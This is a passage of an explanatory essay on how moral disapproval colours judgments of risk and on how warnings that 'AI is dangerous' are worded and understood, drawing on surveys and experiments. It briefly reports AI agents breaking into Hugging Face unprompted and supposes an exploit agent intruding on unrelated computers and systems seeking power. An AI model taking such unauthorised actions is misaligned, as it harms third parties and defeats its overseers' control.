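Finucane and colleagues tried to rule out the third explanation by giving people less time to think. They asked 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate 23 activities and technologies, first for risk and then for benefit, or the other way round. Half the students had unlimited time, and the other half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen and a beep if they were late.

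The results are correlations, which run from −1 (the two ratings always move in opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always move together).

| Correlation between rated risk and rated benefit | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of all 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| The same, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Each student's own ratings, averaged over students | −0.45 | −0.33 |
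| Different students' ratings of one item, averaged over items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The first two rows depend heavily on which items the researchers chose. The last row doesn't, because each of its correlations is for a single item. The largest difference was for alcoholic drinks, with a correlation of 0.07 among the unhurried students and −0.71 among the hurried ones. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the hurried students probably didn't have systematically different experiences of alcohol.

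This is suggestive, but the groups were small, and the difference in the third row was only borderline statistically significant. The hurried students took about 4.4 seconds over each risk rating, compared with 5.5 for the others, and the extra second seems too short for careful analysis. Nobody measured the students' feelings, so the time pressure may have affected their ratings in some other way.

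### Changing one rating and watching the other

Finucane and colleagues' second experiment is stronger because it compares each person's ratings with those the same person gave a few minutes earlier. They asked 213 students at the University of Oregon (219 by the paper's later count) to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology, covering only its risks or only its benefits, and rated everything again. One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low.

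Students read a text that presented nuclear power as low-risk. It said that federal regulators worked at every plant and that the accident at Three Mile Island hadn't harmed anyone's health. After reading it, the students' average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

Individual responses varied a good deal around these averages. Only half of the 657 attempts to change a student's rating succeeded. When an attempt succeeded, the student's other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

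Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people, half American and half British. They preregistered the study, publishing their plans before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They found the same main result, with one exception.

| What people read | Average change in the other rating |
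|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risks fell by 0.14 |

If people judged both risk and benefit by a general feeling, the last group should have rated the risks higher. After reading the text, they rated the benefits much lower, but their risk ratings didn't rise. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of small benefits may not cause much feeling, or that people know useless things are seldom allowed to be very dangerous. Either way, a campaigner who convinces the public that a food preservative has little benefit shouldn't expect them to conclude that it is more dangerous.

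### Is it a feeling or a word?

The replication shows that people's beliefs about risk affect their beliefs about benefit, but, as Efendic and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a feeling connects the two. Neither they nor Finucane's team measured how people felt about nuclear power before and after reading the texts. Efendic and colleagues did ask their American participants about their general mood, which is different from their feelings about nuclear power, and found a somewhat stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit among the more cheerful ones.

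Some of the change may be good reasoning. A person who learns that nuclear plants rarely break down can sensibly expect more electricity from them. Someone who learns that a preservative causes illness may subtract the illness from its benefits "to US society as a whole", which is how the original question was worded.

Efendic and colleagues also raise the possibility that participants take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Participants would then be answering almost the same question twice, and the inverse relation would reflect their vocabulary much more than their beliefs. Researchers could test this by asking for quantities instead, such as how many people a power station will kill in ten years and how many homes it will supply. If the inverse relation disappeared, the wording probably caused it, but if it remained, people would have to be mixing up the facts as well.

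### The same child in more danger

Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016), in *No Child Left Alone*, studied the reverse influence, of moral disapproval on judgments of danger. They wanted to know why American bystanders call the police about a child playing alone in a park but not about a child riding in a car, even though the car ride is much more likely to hurt the child. In six studies, they described children whose parents had left them alone and asked participants how much danger the children were in.

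UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) surveyed 1,328 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The survey used five stories about a child left alone. In one, a ten-month-old slept for 15 minutes in a cool car in a gym's underground garage. In another, an eight-year-old read a book for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block from home. Only the reason for the mother's absence varied within each story. In one version, a car had hit her and briefly knocked her unconscious. In the others, she had gone to work, to volunteer for a charity, to relax or to meet a lover.

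On a scale of 1 to 10, participants rated the danger to a child left alone at 6.99 on average, and the most common answer was 10. They thought the child was in more danger if the mother had left on purpose than if she had been in an accident, and in the most danger if she was with her lover. Sarnecka points out that a planned absence should be safer, because a parent who knows she is leaving can give the child a phone or go over some rules first. The researchers conclude that people think leaving children alone is dangerous because they think it is wrong, as well as the other way round.

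Sarnecka's point explains why a planned absence shouldn't seem worse than an accident, but not why leaving to meet a lover shouldn't seem worse than leaving for work, since the mother planned both absences. A participant might suppose that a mother who leaves her baby to meet a lover is careless in general, and so less likely to have checked the straps on the car seat. That would be a guess about the facts, and possibly a fair one. The results for fathers are harder to explain by carelessness. When a father left for work, participants treated it more like an accident, which they didn't do for mothers, even though the parent's sex doesn't change how safe the garage is.

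The mother's reason had a larger effect on the danger ratings in an experiment that also asked whether she had done something wrong. The researchers had expected the question to reduce the effect, since they thought participants exaggerated the danger partly because they had no other way to express disapproval. They guessed that the extra question made people think harder about morality, according to *Helicopter Parenting and Moral Causation*, a blog post that quotes the paper. The post itself argues that people condemn first, because that is easy, and then pretend that their condemnation is an estimate of risk.

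The ratings can't show how much people exaggerate. A "7" might stand for a small chance that a stranger will take the child or a large chance that the child will cry. The participants were also volunteers on one American website, and more than 80% of them were white. Other countries have other customs. According to Scientific American, Thomas noticed on a trip to Norway that parents often left babies in prams outside cafés while they had lunch, and that people there found this acceptable.

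The pandemic allowed a similar test with a danger people were already thinking about. O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in the preregistered study *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, gave 841 Americans stories about people who might catch the virus. Participants' moral judgements affected how likely they thought infection was, although a virus spreads as easily at a funeral as at a party of the same size in the same room. Relihan told Science News that such effects were small but could still matter, for instance if people repeatedly saw posts that presented a gathering as morally right and therefore fairly safe.

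### Opposition that doesn't depend on risk

Some people say that no estimate of risk, however low, would change their minds about a technology. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported in 2016 that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed genetically modified food. Of those opponents, 71% (about 45% of everyone surveyed) also agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however minor the risks. The researchers called these people absolute opponents. They were more easily disgusted than other people, and disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for beliefs about risks and benefits.

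If those answers are sincere, telling absolute opponents that modified maize is safe to eat won't change their minds. But the psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues disputed both the measure of disgust and the idea that agreeing with such a statement makes somebody an absolutist. Someone who is sure that modified food is harmful may find it hard to imagine that the risks are minor, and may agree with the statement without taking that part seriously. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner had earlier found that people often backed away from similar claims about other subjects when asked to think of counterexamples. The true share of absolute opponents is therefore probably lower than 45%.

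In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed Americans on whether AI should take over each of 940 occupations. People supported this for 30% of the occupations given AI's abilities at the time, and for 58% when asked to suppose that AI did the work better and more cheaply than a person. They found the idea morally repugnant for about 12% of the occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, and still opposed it for these even if AI performed better.

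Much of the opposition to AI at work seems to depend on how well the AI performs, but some of it doesn't. Someone who objects to an AI priest, for example, is unlikely to be afraid that it will injure anyone. Friis and Riley varied how capable and cheap AI was, but not how dangerous it was, so their results don't show whether opponents would change their minds if they heard that the risks were low. They also asked people to suppose that AI was capable and cheap, which is easier than believing it. A person can suppose in a survey that an AI therapist is excellent, but she may not believe a company that tells her its therapist is safe.

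### Bacon and tobacco in the same group

People can also mistake a statement about hazard for one about risk when they have no moral objection to the thing. In October 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages, as "carcinogenic to humans", putting it in Group 1 with tobacco smoke and asbestos.

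A thing belongs in Group 1 if there is convincing evidence that it can cause cancer in people. The classification identifies a hazard, and it doesn't depend on how many cancers the thing causes or how much of it people eat, breathe or touch. Two things in the same group can therefore carry very different risks.

The agency's experts did also estimate the size of the effect. For every 50 grams of processed meat that a person eats each day, roughly one hot dog, the risk of bowel cancer goes up by about 18%. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 people who eat none would get the disease at some point in their lives. Among people who eat a hot dog every day, the number would be

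50 × 1.18 = 59

or nine more in every 1,000. Smoking, by comparison, makes lung cancer at least 15 times as likely. The agency cited an estimate that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, while tobacco causes about a million.

The Guardian's headline nonetheless ranked processed meat alongside smoking as a cause of cancer, and other newspapers made similar comparisons. The two were in the same group, but the headline was misleading about the danger. Within days the World Health Organization had to explain that it wasn't telling people to stop eating processed meat and was saying only that eating less could reduce their risk. Headlines only show what editors wrote, though, and many readers may have understood the difference or kept eating processed meat without thinking about it.

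The agency's wording made the mistake easy to make. "Carcinogenic" describes what a thing can do, but to someone buying sausages it sounds like a judgement of the sausages. People who already objected to killing pigs might also have been more willing to believe that bacon was very dangerous, if moral disapproval affects judgements of danger here as it does with unattended children.

### Influence without identity

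"Dangerous" and "bad" express different judgements, even if one can influence the other, just as seeing a high price often makes people enjoy a wine more. The participants in these experiments could tell danger and wrongdoing apart. When a car had knocked the mother unconscious, they still thought her child was in danger, but they rated her wrongdoing at an average of only 3.05 on a ten-point scale.

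Danger is often a good reason for moral criticism. A parent who leaves a toddler beside a deep pond does wrong mainly because the toddler might drown. But moral disapproval is a good reason to expect danger only if what people disapprove of makes harm more likely or more severe. If a company lied about its last safety test, its customers have good reason to think its next product is more dangerous. Underpaying its cleaners is also wrong, but it gives customers no reason to think the product is more dangerous unless the cleaning affects safety.

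## How risk claims about AI are worded and heard

A newspaper reader who comes across the sentence "AI is dangerous" can't tell whether the writer is estimating a risk, condemning a technology or accusing a company. Moral opinions and beliefs about risk already influence each other, and so short a sentence does little to keep them apart. The reader could take it in any of these ways:

| What the reader hears | What would count against it |
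|---|---|
| AI may injure the people who use it | Records showing that users rarely come to harm |
| Criminals can use AI to harm others | Evidence that it helps their victims more than it helps them |
| AI may act against everyone, though nobody asked it to | Evidence that AI systems keep to their instructions when nobody is checking |
| AI should not exist | A good argument that its benefits justify its dangers |
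| The people who make AI are wicked | Evidence that they took care and told the truth |

Someone can accept every claim that AI causes injuries, aids crimes or takes unauthorized actions and still think it is worth having. Accusations against AI's makers are a separate matter, because how dangerous a technology is doesn't show whether the people who built it were careful or honest.

Experts disagree about which of these meanings deserves attention. A survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the most pressing risk at present was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another complained that people assume such warnings are only about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

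### Two speakers who are both right

Even people who mean only that AI can do harm may have different cases in mind. An autonomous weapon kills people when it works as its makers intended. A language model or a face-recognition system has ordinary uses, but a fraudster or a secret policeman can misuse it. An AI system that pursues a goal could be dangerous even without a malicious user, because it might try to acquire money, computers or influence, which help with almost any goal.

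People can say "AI is bad" about AI weapons, criminal misuse of AI, and AI systems that seek power, but the remedies have little in common. A weapons treaty doesn't stop fraud, and arresting fraudsters doesn't restrain a system that acts on its own. Societies have dealt with weapons and misuse for centuries but have hardly any experience with machines that seek power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took harmful actions that no user had requested, though that is far from acting against everyone.

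Speakers may also disagree about how careful a user has to be. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, proposes four levels of safety in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*

| Level | Who may usually use it | Example | If AI is at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can use it safely | Nobody | The most destructive weapons | Even a carefully designed system would kill everyone, so development should stop |
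| 2. Safe only with great care | Trained professionals | An airliner | A few companies should control it and sell access online |
| 3. Safe unless someone is reckless or malicious | Almost anyone, perhaps with a licence | A car | The main worry is a terrorist or a mad scientist |
| 4. Nobody can do serious harm with it | Anyone | Whatever passengers may take on a plane | No special precautions are needed |

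Crawford imagines one person saying that AI is safe because trained professionals can avoid the known pitfalls, and another replying that it is dangerous because a malicious person could do a lot of harm with it. If AI is at level 2 or 3, both are correct. Their claims seem to contradict each other because neither person has mentioned who is using it.

Crawford admits that the scale is oversimplified. Safety depends on laws and customs as well as the technology, and accidents may need a different scale from deliberate misuse. The second problem is serious for AI because a model that almost never harms an honest user might still help a terrorist kill thousands, and a single number would not show both facts.

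The levels also don't measure whether a technology is good. Crawford notes that societies decide how tightly to regulate something partly by how much they value it. So two people could agree that AI is at level 2 and still disagree about whether to build it.

### Does it sound hostile to all technology?

Some people object that "AI is dangerous" sounds like a complaint about technology in general. The usual reply is that many of those who worry most about AI are enthusiastic about other technologies, often including nuclear power, vaccines and self-driving cars, and often use AI heavily themselves. Similarly, people generally understand that someone who worries about bridge safety wants bridges to stay up and doesn't oppose building them.

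"AI" covers spam filters and satnavs as well as systems that might one day outwit everybody, so a listener who knows nothing about the speaker may reasonably think a warning about AI applies to all of them. Some campaigners against AI do dislike modern technology, so it isn't always unfair to suspect a speaker of this. A speaker can avoid most of the suspicion by naming the kind of system she means, as in "No company should train a system that can copy itself to other people's computers."

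### Does it blame the machine?

Some critics also complain that calling AI dangerous shifts responsibility from people to a piece of mathematics. These critics often accept something like the neutrality thesis. They think a public that fears the machine will forget to ask who built it, who sold it and who profits from it.

Calling a thing dangerous doesn't usually excuse anyone. When a neighbour says that a dog is dangerous, most people ask who owns it. Research suggests that people react similarly to AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people overwhelmingly blamed the developers or users of a harmful algorithm.

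In a survey, Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans stories about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, someone asks it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Many participants wanted governments, companies, users and the public to deal with the risks. They knew about faults that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that start earlier, such as in how developers collect data. So people may be ready to hold developers responsible without knowing which of their practices create the risks.

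The complaint is stronger against language that makes AI sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such language by editing published articles about language models and recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. In one version of an article, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers randomly assigned participants to one version and asked for their views before and after reading it. One task was to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant.

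The humanlike wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the articles about both technologies, the results for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all the rankings of responsibility, favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect, and the remaining result was inconclusive. But participants read the articles in a single session, and years of headlines about what AI "wants" might have more influence.

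### Does it advertise the product?

A company that calls its own product dangerous is also telling customers that the product is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing concerns about malicious uses. In many headlines this became "too dangerous to release". OpenAI published the full model that November. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and OpenAI limited access to the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

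Critics suspect that such announcements are marketing. Some also argue that all talk of extinction helps the industry, because it makes AI sound very important and draws attention away from harms companies are already responsible for. In a June 2025 survey of the public in five countries, 42% thought that AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

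A company's warning about its own AI can be good publicity and also be true, so the people at risk should check it even if the company may be boasting. The useful evidence is what outsiders can verify and what the company gives up by acting on the warning. When OpenAI reports two unknown software flaws to the software's maintainers, they can confirm that the flaws exist. A company gives up revenue if it refuses to sell a model for six months, but not if it only calls the model frighteningly clever on the day it goes on sale.

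GPT-2 was far less dangerous than the headlines suggested. OpenAI may still have been right to delay releasing the full model, since it had to decide before anyone knew how people would use it. But each warning that isn't followed by harm makes the next one easier to dismiss, which is a good reason to name the specific danger. Readers in 2019 would have learned more from "This model can write convincing fake reviews by the thousand" than from "too dangerous".

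### Does softer wording hide the stakes?

Other people make the opposite complaint, that everyone else is too polite about the risks. If a company's engineers believe its product might kill everybody, then "AI presents challenges as well as opportunities" is dishonest because it greatly understates the danger they see.

People who warn about AI risks face pressure to say less. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". The contrast is misleading, because a future harm can be as much of a risk as a present one. The editors could more fairly have said that they thought the probability was low or the evidence was poor.

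The subject doesn't seem to appeal to people, which gives campaigners a practical reason to avoid it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so on average they saw each message about three times.

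Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, and came fourth out of six even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked them more than most groups did. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that any of them changed a participant's mind or led anyone to sign a petition. The wording also mattered. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. Better messages about extinction might have ranked higher.

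A campaigner who accepts the result can honestly talk about children first if she believes that AI threatens both children and everyone else. If she doesn't think the danger to children is serious and mentions it only because it tests well, she is misleading her audience. Softer wording is a problem when it replaces the speaker's real opinion. Wording can be precise without being soft, as in "this could kill everyone in the city."

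### Allies who want the same brake for different reasons

People who think AI is dangerous often end up on the same side as people who think it is bad for art, jobs or the environment. For example, an illustrator whose work was used to train an image generator and a researcher who worries that AI could escape from a laboratory may both support a law that slows AI companies down, even if the illustrator doesn't care about escapes and the researcher likes the generator's pictures.

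Each side gains from the alliance. Those who fear a catastrophe gain supporters whose complaints are easy to understand. In the survey from June 2025, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns on such everyday worries will make AI a more important political issue and lead to rules that also reduce the severe risks. Illustrators and workers gain the support of scientists whom governments will listen to, and a reason for urgency that copyright disputes seldom have.

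*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that one worry about AI generally adds to another instead of replacing it. The terms come from economics, where butter is a complement to bread and margarine is a substitute for butter. If the article is right, a person who starts to worry about her job will become more willing to listen to warnings about weapons.

The alliance can also break up easily. Suppose 30% of voters want to slow AI because they think it is dangerous, 35% want to slow it because of art and jobs, and 10% of voters belong to both groups. Together they make up 30 + 35 − 10, or 55%, a majority. If the government then makes companies pay illustrators and retrain workers, the 25% who cared only about art and jobs may be satisfied. The remaining 30% can't pass anything by themselves, even though the danger is the same as before.

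One programmer, who left his job to work on a severe risk from AI, has written about his doubts over having other critics of AI as allies. He thinks many of their objections are weak. He believes they exaggerate how much energy and water AI uses, and he expects people to spend more time making art as it becomes easier to make. He takes unemployment, scams and cheating at school much more seriously. But he and these critics would move what he calls a "faster or slower" lever in the same direction, and political movements usually need supporters with very different values.

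But he also thinks that reflexive opposition to new things has done great harm to housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he doesn't want to encourage it. For now he keeps objecting to arguments he thinks are wrong, while trying to put more emphasis on where he and the other critics agree. A commenter replied that he had better uses for his time than correcting people who already roughly agreed with him about what to do.

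Bad arguments can do damage later, though the commenter has a point about time. A law based on a mistaken belief about water might push data centres to wetter regions and leave every AI model as dangerous as before. Opponents who refute the claim about water may persuade the public that the other warnings are just as careless. Allies can avoid some of this damage by agreeing on a policy and giving their own reasons for it.

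### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

The alliance would be bad for illustrators and workers if talk of extinction made the public forget about them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one of three topics: catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

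The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

| Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Change | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, Study 1 | +0.18 | 1 to 5 |
| AI's capability to cause them, Study 3 | +0.12 | 1 to 5 |
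| How large their impact would be, Study 2 | −0.42 | 1 to 10 |
| How large their impact would be, Study 3 | +0.11 | 1 to 10 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result here that suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. After they adjusted for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold. There was no such fall in Study 3, which was larger, and the increase in its capability rating wasn't significant after adjustment either. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

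This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. But participants could give high ratings to both kinds of harm, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as having settled the matter.

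News coverage offers some evidence about institutions. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language articles published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Societal risks were the most common of six categories, existential risks came fifth and environmental risks last. The proportions varied with the outlet's politics. Extinction evidently didn't dominate press coverage in those years, though nobody knows what journalists would have written about if they had never heard of it.

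### When people hear "dangerous" as "bad"

Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people three unedited articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. The session did change some opinions.

They measured the changes with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as probable if opinions changed as if they didn't.

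| Question | Result after reading about AI's dangers |
|---|---|
| Is AI's effect on society positive or negative? | More negative (Bayes factor about 147,000) |
| Can testing make AI safer? | Less confident (about 37) |
| Could humans lose control of AI? | Inconclusive |
| How responsible is the developer for a harm? | Little or no change (about 3 in favour of no change) |

Articles about the dangers of AI clearly lowered people's opinion of AI as a whole, but the evidence that they made people more afraid of losing control of it was inconclusive. Readers may have heard "dangerous" as "bad", or they may have counted the harms against AI, which is sound reasoning. The questions about losing control also differed before and after the reading, which would make a change harder to detect. No comparison group read equally gloomy articles about something else, so it is hard to rule out that the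 reading just put people in a bad mood.

Opinion polls could show how many people separate the two judgements, but their published totals seldom do. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, and 31% in the survey of five countries were confident that AI would benefit humanity. If both figures applied to the same population, anywhere from 0% to 31% of it could think AI is both dangerous and beneficial, because the 31% might all belong to the other 40% or all to the worried 60%. To find the actual share, pollsters would have to report how the same people answered both questions.

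People can also worry about AI without treating it as a priority. When asked to rank problems, respondents to the same survey put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### What opponents disagree about

Experts, at least, mostly don't clash over values when they argue publicly about AI. We would expect many such clashes if people confused danger with badness all the time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where the two arguments first diverged.

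| | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose conclusions contradict each other | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| Disagreements rooted in causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Disagreements rooted in forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |

Only 11% of the disagreements about extinction came from differences in values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures as they did with spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

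In arguments about relationships, by contrast, the optimist and the pessimist didn't contradict each other in about three quarters of the pairs. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots, said that such programs could reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements but preferred real human contact. More evidence about loneliness wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about what a good relationship is.

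These results fit the idea that people often talk past each other, but they come from a narrow group. Fridman mostly interviews scientists and entrepreneurs, and an illustrator who thinks AI companies stole her drawings might argue very differently. Some premises, including 42.5% of those about values, are the language models' guesses at what speakers left unstated. A shared dread of extinction can also hide a disagreement about values, because two people may accept very different risks of it in return for a cure for ageing.

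For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 people who work with AI. They found recurring disputes over how developers make AI, whether it is more like a tool or a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. People who think of AI as a tool will probably take "AI is dangerous" as a remark about its users, while those who think of it as a mind may take it as a remark about the machine. Anthis and colleagues also found that people struggle to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society, and calling AI "dangerous" doesn't help them decide.

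### One claim in four versions

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that finds and exploits flaws in software, and a critic calls the agent dangerous. She could be more precise in at least four ways, depending on how she thinks danger relates to badness.

If she thinks only uses of a technology can be bad, she could say: "Criminals could use this agent to shut down hospitals and endanger patients, with far fewer skilled people than they need now. The police should go after the criminals, and the company should check who its customers are."

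If she weighs danger against benefits, she might say, "Selling the agent to everybody this month would probably harm more hospital patients through attacks than it protects through repairs. Giving it to the hospitals' engineers first would do more good. The company should delay the public sale until the engineers have repaired the worst flaws."

A critic who objects only to unreasonable danger might say, "The agent can break into the computers of businesses unrelated to its task. A version that connects only to an approved list of machines would work almost as well and cost little more. The company should sell that version or pay for the damage this one does."

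Someone who thinks that enough danger makes a technology wrong to build could say, "A much more capable successor would have at least a 5% chance of killing everyone, and we would avoid that risk by not building it. No company should build it unless the risk falls below an agreed limit, whatever diseases it might cure."

She could believe all four claims, or only the one about the approved list. Her opponents would also know what to dispute. A hospital engineer could tell her how long repairs take, and a programmer could tell her whether the list would make the agent useless. Anyone who rejected the 5% figure would have to offer another or explain why nobody can give one.

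These versions are much longer than "AI is dangerous", and a headline writer would probably shorten them to that. No experiment has yet shown that such rewording changes anyone's mind. Hou and colleagues compared humanlike with mechanical descriptions, Hoes and Gilardi compared different subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages by their appeal. Researchers could test this by giving one group the vague claim and another a precise one, then asking both how likely the harm is and, separately, whether AI is good or bad overall. If both groups thought the harm equally likely but the second was less inclined to condemn AI as a whole, the precise wording would have helped people separate the two judgements.
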